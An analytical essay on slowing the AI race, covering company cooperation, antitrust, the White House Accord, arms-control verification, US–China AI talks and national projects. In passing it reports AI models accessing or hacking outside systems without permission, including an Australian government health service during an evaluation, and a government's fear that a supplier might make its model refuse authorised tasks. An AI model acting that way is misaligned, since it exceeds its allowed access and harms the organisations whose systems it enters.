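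The Boeing 737 MAX is the closest of these examples to a private AI race. Boeing developed the aircraft under pressure from a new Airbus model and gave it software that could push the nose down when a single sensor failed. Boeing did not mention the software in the pilots' manual. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of its checking to Boeing, but after the second crash it grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

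Independent oversight appears to matter more than whether a government or a company runs the programme. Oversight was weak before both the Boeing crashes and the Apollo fire, and public scrutiny helped to force changes after each. A government can usually impose independent oversight on companies more easily than on its own secret programmes. This favours private development under strong regulation, but gives little support to an unregulated private race.

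### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how the US government would treat a company that set limits on military use of its AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept that wording. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

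On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they can still use it in their other business.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers. A federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked one of the designations in March, and in August a judge found that designation unlawful. She ruled that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory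 Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further appeal.

The Pentagon has a serious argument, because in a democracy elected leaders and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and a general cannot rely on software that its supplier might change. Anthropic's position is also reasonable, since the law may not yet cover the kinds of surveillance and weapons that AI makes possible. The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits, and a government that wants to set them itself may still choose strict ones.

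The dispute is limited evidence about safety because it involved one company and one administration, and was mainly about misuse. A military that rejects a supplier's restrictions on surveillance may still work hard to avoid losing control of its own systems. But the case shows that a government can want fewer restrictions than a company does, and can penalise the company for insisting on more. The dispute reached the courts and the newspapers because the developer and the government were separate organisations. In a government-run laboratory, the same disagreement would be between officials and their superiors, and secrecy rules could keep it from the public.

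## Can companies hold back without a government?

Anthropic lost a customer in its dispute with the Pentagon, but a company that slows its research risks losing its place in the industry. That risk is one reason to doubt, as Tomasik did, that a dozen private developers could coordinate. Yet in September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

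### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They consider two companies that each choose whether to develop AI responsibly or cut corners. If p is the chance that the other company will be responsible, being responsible is worthwhile when

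p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Here, *a* is the company's payoff if both are responsible, *b* if it alone is responsible, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a is 10, b is 0, c is 8 and d is 2. The company will act responsibly only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. This confidence is the condition Askell and colleagues call trust. The other four conditions concern the payoffs, and any one of the changes below reduces the trust a company needs from 50% to 33%.

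| Condition | Change in the example |
|---|---|
| Larger shared gains if both are responsible | a rises from 10 to 12 |
| Less exposure if the rival cheats | b rises from 0 to 1 |
| Smaller gains from cheating | c falls from 8 to 6 |
| Larger shared losses if both cut corners | d falls from 2 to 1 |

Trust does not help if a company gains more by cheating a responsible rival than by cooperating with it. If c were 11, the company would cut corners even when certain that its rival would not.

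The more companies join an agreement, the more each must trust the others. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), the White House official Ryan Baasch counts "at least five frontier AI labs". If one cheater can ruin an agreement among five companies, a company that needs to be 50% confident that all the others will comply must think each of its four rivals about 84% likely to do so.

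### The conditions in 2026

Some companies have tried to build trust by giving outsiders access. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Such evaluators could notice a broken promise early, but this would reassure other companies only if the evaluators were free to tell them.

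There are also reasons to distrust the companies. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has opposed a coordinated slowdown. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The shared gains from slowing down could be large, and avoiding a disaster is only one of them. Companies can use the computing power they no longer need for research to serve paying customers, so a slower race would not have to reduce their revenue. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests moving resources from the riskiest research to new applications and safety work.

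Exposure and the gains from cheating are less favourable to cooperation. In Gan's model of the race, three evenly matched labs each have a 33% chance of winning the prize. A lab that gets a year ahead of the other two has a 55% chance, and by the same formula a lab that falls a year behind has a 17% chance. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading labs are close together, and in 2026 those labs were very close. Baasch said that one lab's model overtook another's on some test every week.

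When companies overtake each other often, a new model also has little time to earn money as the best on the market. If it would have held that position for three months, a one-month delay for safety tests could take away a third of its best sales period. But a company that falls behind can hope to catch up soon. Askell and colleagues point out that a race may have no finish line, and that latecomers can learn from the leader's work.

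A lead would matter more if AI took over AI research, because the leading company's systems could then extend that lead. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect this research to be fully automated by 2028. It also notes that, as of August 2026, independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities.

The losses that everyone shares when companies rush have become easier to see. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, besides OpenAI's incident in the summer, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident too. Anthropic's share prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that believes this has a strong reason to want everyone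 to slow down, even though it would bear only a tiny part of the loss.

### What stands in the way of an agreement

A company may slow down on its own, but agreeing with its rivals to do so may be illegal. US competition law, or antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The standard example is a cartel whose members agree to produce less so that prices rise. An agreement to delay better models looks similar, even if the motive is safety. Nine days after Amodei's appeal, Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers. (SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.)

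Antitrust law does leave room for cooperation on safety. Gan notes that the Department of Justice assesses qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Shared safety tests would probably pass more easily than an agreement to slow development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether existing law can already separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion, or whether an agreement to slow down needs special protection.

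AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubts the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption to work on safety.

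Competition law does not stop a company from pausing alone or, in general, from independently deciding to follow a rival that has paused, so the critics are right that it is not a reason to do nothing. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model stop in this way, without any agreement. But the law obstructs the arrangement that would reassure companies most, a written limit with penalties. A court that found such a contract illegal would not enforce it against a company that broke it.

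Investors make it harder for a company to pause alone. In late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and investors who pay that much expect a great deal of growth. Altman postponed selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay spares OpenAI scrutiny from public shareholders for a while, but it still has to raise money from private investors.

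A slowdown among the leaders also helps the companies behind them. If the leaders halve their speed, a newcomer that is six months behind and continues at full speed catches up within a year. The newcomer might slow down somewhat too, since it would have fewer new discoveries to copy.

Downloadable models make newcomers harder to control. R1, the Chinese model that surprised US officials in January 2025, was downloadable. Once a developer releases such a model, anyone with enough computing power can copy and modify it, and no later agreement can withdraw it. Five or six companies could agree to delay the most advanced systems, but they could not limit what others do with models already released.

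### Competing to be safer

Competition can also encourage safety. Askell and colleagues explain that customers who can tell which product is safer will pay more for it, while a company that causes accidents may lose customers and face lawsuits and new regulations. Fortune (2026) observes that many of Anthropic's precautions against catastrophe have also made its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses want. Amodei's warnings therefore help advertise the company's products, though Fortune does not suggest that he is insincere.

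OpenAI's promise to copy Anthropic's evaluator scheme is a small piece of evidence for this kind of competition. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Altman said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". But both decisions could also be responses to public criticism and the recent hacking incidents, and neither shows that customers reward caution.

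Customers can reward a developer for safety only when they can see it. A bank can check whether a model makes mistakes in the bank's accounts, but it cannot easily judge whether the next model might escape its developer's control. The OpenAI models that attacked outside systems in July were unreleased, so no customer could have compared them with a safer product. Many of the possible victims of such an attack are also not customers.

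In other industries, rules usually support competition on safety. Askell and colleagues suggest that regulation, liability and market pressure together keep drug companies from racing to the bottom on safety. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, said in an Associated Press article carried by ABC News that people tolerate "significant AI failures" but not airline crashes.

Companies have also set up their own watchdogs, with mixed results. American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and the chemical industry created Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider the nuclear institute more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor it and impose penalties. If so, even the more successful of the two relied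 on a government.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no such regulator behind it. President Trump signed it in September with leaders of five AI companies and the chip maker Nvidia. They included Zuckerberg, who had opposed a coordinated slowdown. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
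- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may raise competition law concerns. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start". It has no penalties or speed limit and does not require companies to publish their audit results. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had already promised them.

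Audits could increase trust if companies could see each other's results, but would do little to change what a company loses by slowing down alone or gains by hurrying while others wait. Gan finds that this limits how much the Accord can achieve. The table shows what happens in the model's three-lab race if every lab has to use more than the usual 5% of its computing power for safety.

| Share spent on safety | Share spent on capability research | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule on speed |
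|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

(The research shares are for labs that race.) Extra safety work reduces the risk, but the labs offset part of the benefit by racing faster, because each month of delay now avoids less danger while the prize for arriving early is as large as before. They also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. In Gan's model, making it 25% more productive would lower the risk to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

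Gan may overstate this effect. At a 25% safety share, the labs in the model put all their remaining computing power into research and leave none for customers. They can do this because the model leaves out income from customers. A real company would need that income, so it might not be able to speed up as much.

### When one company slows down alone

Gan also considers a single lab that slows down while its two rivals can still choose their speed. The last column of the table shows the prize, calculated from these results with Gan's formula.

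| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk somewhat. Its rivals slow a little too, because they have one fewer serious competitor. But even the most restrained lab achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring, and it almost certainly loses the prize, because it finishes about four years after the others. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of each lab's business, rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

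A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not last in this model. At the common rule's slow speed, each lab would gain by breaking the pledge, because another month's delay avoids too little hazard to be worthwhile to a racing lab. But the labs in Gan's model choose a single speed for the whole race and cannot retaliate. Real companies can watch each other and respond, so a pledge might survive if outside evaluators exposed cheating quickly. However, the Accord contains no pledge on speed for evaluators to check.

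### Why employees asked the government for help

In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help slow AI development. By IFP's count, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed it. IFP identifies three claims behind the request: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would create serious risks, and preparing a way to control the pace is a good response.

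IFP finds the most support for the claim about automation. The length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling roughly every seven months. The evidence on the risks is weaker and consists more of argument than measurement. IFP also finds the word "pacing" vague. It proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and moving resources elsewhere only if a company crosses one. Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

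The statement shows that many people inside these companies do not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. OpenAI has similarly called for mandatory national safety requirements, and Amodei wants government help in agreeing on limits to the rate of progress. This is what we would expect if each company would accept a limit that also bound its rivals but would not adopt one alone.

Established companies might also ask for regulation to keep newcomers out. The rules they support could help to distinguish this motive from a wish to hold back. Expensive licences for every developer would mainly hurt small companies, whereas a limit on how fast the most advanced systems can be developed would apply first to the companies asking for it. Even that limit could benefit a leader about to be overtaken.

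Without a government, companies can still admit evaluators or delay a product by a few weeks without falling far behind. Slowing automated research could set a company back much further, because a rival that continued might build a lead that kept growing. The employees asked the government to help slow this kind of research.

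## Have governments managed to restrain each other?

Governments, like companies, are reluctant to slow down alone. Tomasik hoped that two governments could strike a bargain, and rival governments have signed many treaties on dangerous weapons. But in most of these treaties, they gave up weapons they did not much want or could not yet make work.

### The arms-control record

The arms-control scholar Greenwood concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technology that the United States wanted and could build. Even the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, is consistent with this, because neither country could then build a defence that would stop a large attack. Congress voted to close the only American site in 1975, soon after it became operational. When the United States later wanted a different kind of missile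 defence, it withdrew from the treaty.

Another 1972 agreement, SALT I, froze each side's number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. The United States was already fitting several warheads to a single missile, the Soviet Union soon did the same, and both arsenals grew.

Limits on nuclear tests had a similar gap. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect each other's explosions from a distance. Small underground tests were harder to tell apart from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviet Union offered no more than three, and the treaty did not cover underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers carried out more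 tests after it than before.

The best evidence against Greenwood's conclusion came a year later. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, including the Pershing II, a modern American missile that worked well. However, NATO had approved the Pershing II's deployment together with an offer to negotiate, so the United States wanted the missile partly as something to trade.

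The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew. The United States had publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, but five years of complaints did not make Russia give it up. China was another reason to leave, because it had never joined the treaty and owned many missiles of the banned kind. An agreement between two governments may not last if a third becomes a serious competitor.

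Nuclear arms control had the same difficulty in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February, and Trump wanted a new one that included China. But as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains, China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each. The three leaders met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks.

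Even two governments have more than two decision-makers between them. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier.

### Why some limits worked better than others

Governments give up a weapon more easily when it has little military value. Chemical weapons kill unprotected civilians more reliably than soldiers with masks and suits. In 1985, eight years before countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. It also helps if rivals can see the weapon from outside and inspectors can check what rivals can't see.

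| What governments limited | Military value to them at the time | How they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests above ground | Moderate, since underground tests could replace them | From a distance | The superpowers complied |
| Intermediate-range missiles | High | Inspectors at bases and factories | Both sides complied at first, but the treaty collapsed after 32 years |
| Chemical weapons | Low for the major powers | Inspectors at stockpiles and chemical plants | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria hid some weapons and used them |
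| Biological weapons | Uncertain | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban |

The INF inspections were unusually intrusive. For up to 13 years, the United States could keep inspectors living beside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, to check what came out, and the Soviet Union could do the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors needed to recognise and measure missiles but did not need to know how to build one.

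Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals often cannot find a level of openness that suits both, because an inspection thorough enough to expose cheating may also show an enemy where to attack. In AI, an inspection could also help a rival catch up, because someone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run the model without having paid to develop it.

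Imprecise checks can also make a country appear to be cheating. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to the power of 150,000 tons of TNT. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from how much the ground shook. For years they made too little allowance for the hard rock under the main Soviet test site, which carries seismic waves unusually well, so they overestimated the explosions there. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

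Advanced AI does badly on the first condition because the United States wants it and can build it, and Greenwood found no success in such cases. A ban on superintelligence alone would have better prospects. If both governments believed that nobody could control a superintelligence, they would lose little by promising not to build one, much as they lost little by giving up nerve gas. They could keep the AI that helps their economies and armies, but inspectors would have to distinguish the permitted systems from the forbidden ones.

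### What inspectors could count

Computing power is the most visible part of AI development. The calculations below show how many chips and how much electricity a 100-day training run needs. They assume that developers use Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 10^15 operations a second, and achieve 40% of that speed in practice. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

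| Size of training run (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days | Electricity, in average US homes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 34,000 |
| 10^24 | 290 | 340 |
| 10^22 | 3 | 3 |

A data centre for the largest of these runs is hard to hide because it needs a large power connection and cooling equipment, and satellites can observe its construction over many months. A new site could therefore be discovered before it is useful. In the simple repeated game described earlier, two governments could tolerate up to 13 months of undetected cheating, and discovery would probably take less time than that. The hardware for the middle run would fit in an ordinary commercial building, and the hardware for the smallest would fit in an office.

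Inspectors could also track AI chips. Most advanced AI chips come from a few factories, mainly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, which rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner claims. They would have to do this at China's own factories too. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was "probably many years behind".

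To find out who uses the chips in each country, inspectors would need data centres' customer records as well as a count of the chips. Chinese companies, for example, can rent computing power in data centres abroad, which is why the US Commerce Department extended its chip restrictions to such rentals in November.

Inspectors who find the chips still have to determine how they are being used, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is working on, and that the developer keep a record of its training. Inspectors would repeat small parts of that training to see whether the record matched the snapshots. They could do this in a secure facility that both sides trusted, so that neither had to hand over its models.

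A cruder method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, whereas a few chips can handle a customer's request on their own. Slower connections would therefore obstruct large training runs but allow most ordinary services. The method becomes less useful as developers learn to train models across distant sites.

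### What they could miss

The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that governments could not verify a ban on dangerous AI research. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and large industrial plants, while AI researchers mainly need computers and ideas. He therefore thought a ban would restrain the countries that obeyed it and leave the research to the rest.

Since 2010 the most advanced AI has come to depend on enormous data centres, which weakens the objection. To enforce an agreement, governments would need to find only the projects that could overtake everyone else, rather than every researcher with a laptop, and these projects have needed tens of thousands of chips.

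But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. If the computing power required for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that now takes 29,000 chips to train in 100 days would take about 450 after four years and 7 after eight. A fixed limit on computing power would then prevent less and less, as SALT I did when missiles began to carry more warheads. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or slow research on algorithms.

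That research is much harder to inspect. A new algorithm may fit on a few pages, and a researcher can remember it. Inspectors could interview researchers, read internal messages and reward people who report violations, but a government determined to cheat could keep its team small and watch its members closely. In 1989, a defector exposed the Soviet breach of the biological weapons ban, 14 years after the treaty took effect.

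Baker and colleagues (2025) think verification is possible for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they describe six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers. If six fully independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 88%. Real methods would not be fully independent, because a state that can intimidate whistleblowers may also be able to tamper with devices. Baker and colleagues also warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies.

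So McGinnis was probably wrong about large projects and right about small ones. Governments could rely mostly on counting chips if they signed an agreement soon, but if they signed one after several more years of progress, they would need to know much more about what researchers were doing.

### A draft agreement against superintelligence

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until developers can continue safely. People could keep using existing AI that the coalition considers safe.

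The main limits depend on computing power:

- The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twenty times that.
- Developers may carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but have to report them and accept monitoring.
- Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, have to keep them in facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen such chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

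The third limit supports the first. At the speeds assumed above, 16 hidden chips would need about five years to complete a run of 10^24 operations. But if the computing power needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, then after a little over seven years the same 16 chips could take just 100 days to train a model as capable as one that now requires 10^26 operations.

For this reason the draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, such as work on much more efficient training. If the ban lengthened each halving from eight months to three years, the seven years would become about 32. So even a ban that many people evaded could gain a lot of time.

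To catch cheats, the draft adds challenge inspections, in which one member can demand access to a suspicious site in another. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the same right, but none of them used it in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because a false accusation would be embarrassing. For serious violations the draft allows "protective actions", which begin with measures such as trade restrictions and can extend to sabotage or force. Countries outside the agreement could face them too.

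As with the deterrence strategy discussed earlier, the threat of attack gives a government a reason to hide or defend its data centres. But the inspectors would give members better information than spies can, and with a written rule, each government would know in advance what it must not do.

The ban on research would face strong opposition in democracies. It would make some kinds of computer science illegal, and officials would decide which ones but could not always explain their decisions in public. A government could also use the monitoring system to watch political opponents or to protect favoured companies. Nuclear secrecy laws are a partial precedent, but far fewer people work on nuclear weapons than on AI.

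The low limit on training runs would also require different sacrifices from the two countries. The leading country would give up its advantage, and Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep theirs as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. A freeze at current levels would preserve the lead, but China would have the same reason to refuse as it has with nuclear warheads. The two countries might accept equal limits if both feared the technology more than they feared each other.

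MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that further progress in AI could make the draft less effective. The second problem grew during 2026. A hidden team could use existing models to search for better algorithms, and inspectors watching those models would have to distinguish this from ordinary programming.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

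The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, talks about AI resumed as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the two sides held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September.

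Xi then visited Washington, where the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. Berkowitz notes that some people compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

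Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, China might think the US government had ordered the attack. This is realistic, since OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what should happen after a warning.

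The November talks could have settled some of this. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods and wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before release. A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?"), went further, calling for common definitions of a major risk and of serious loss of control, deadlines for reporting incidents, and consequences for governments that fail to report them. The commentary comes from a media account linked to Chinese state television, so it may reflect official thinking, but it was not a formal proposal.

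It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for it. A week later, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still mentioned it only as planned for that month.

The leaders' own meeting on 19 November produced two general statements. Trump said that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. A Caixin headline summarised Xi's position more broadly, as ensuring that AI always stays under human control.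 Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work.

That pledge would be very hard to verify. A drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update can remove the approval step within minutes. Both governments risk little by making the promise because neither can catch the other breaking it. The pledge may still help if each government already wants its generals to keep control of their weapons.

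The rivalry continued around the summit. Three days before it, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the day of the summit, Trump opposed worldwide rules while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. Xi's request committed China to little, since it included no offer to let inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

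The Cold War suggests that a communication channel between rival governments can become more useful over time but does not slow a race. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, but they did not agree until 1971 on which events each had to report to the other immediately, such as an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The Soviet stockpile still grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

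Abiri considers the incident channel a good first step but points out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Each government could start by requiring safety tests at home and showing the other the results. This would not require inspectors in secret laboratories, but it would not cover systems that companies and armies never release.

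## Would one national project be safer than several competing companies?

A government that cannot reach an agreement with its rival can still end the race among its own AI companies by merging them or taking them over to form a national project. This would leave fewer competitors, but each might try harder to win.

Governments can also take partial control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the state seizes a company, from "soft" nationalisation, in which private owners keep the company but the state gains early access to its models and a say in their release. The article places the United States on the soft path in mid-2026. Soft nationalisation differs from a single national project because it can leave several companies racing each other.

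### What would a merger change?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare the likely effects of one American-led project with those of several. They are more confident about some effects than others.

| Effect of a merger | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| American companies stop racing each other | Probable, but the benefit is small if good regulation would have slowed them anyway |
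| Power becomes more concentrated | Probable, but the amount depends on the project's design |
| The American project moves faster | Uncertain, because bureaucracy could cancel the gain from pooled computing power |
| China speeds up | A guess, though Hadshar and Davidson expect it |
| Models become harder to steal | Uncertain, because thieves would also try harder |

Even ending the domestic race might help only modestly. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and the companies would lose their reasons to check each other's systems and publish safety research. Hadshar and Davidson also thought the government could regulate the worst effects of competition without a merger. But the White House Accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development, so a merger looks more useful in the actual race than in the well-regulated one they had in mind.

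Some effects of a merger are hard to predict, including its effect on the risk of theft. Suppose each of three companies has a 20% chance of having its best model stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its model is 49%. A merged project with the same security as one company would have a 20% chance, unless thieves tried harder. A project with all of America's best researchers would be a very attractive target, and if the extra attacks raised its risk to 49%, the merger would no longer reduce the risk of theft. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to stop criminals and small states than to stop China, which has the skill to steal models and would have a stronger motive. The government could also help several companies protect their models without merging them.

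### How ending one race can speed up another

Suppose three American companies each need 36 months to build AGI and a Chinese company needs 48. The United States is a year ahead, but no American company can spend that year on safety, because if it stops for even a month, it falls behind the other two.

The three companies then merge. They have three times the computing power of one company, but some of it goes to waste and decisions take longer, so suppose the project is only 1.5 times as fast and needs 24 months. If China does not react, the American lead grows from 12 months to 24, and the project could pause for almost two years to take precautions and still finish first.

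But China might merge its own companies. If it also became 1.5 times as fast, it would need 32 months, and the American lead would shrink to 8 months, because speeding up both sides by the same factor divides the gap between them by that factor. Even if China became only a third faster, the American lead would fall back to 12 months.

| Arrangement | US finishes at full speed | China finishes | Longest pause before the US loses its lead |
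|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, no common rule | 36 months | 48 months | None for a company acting alone |
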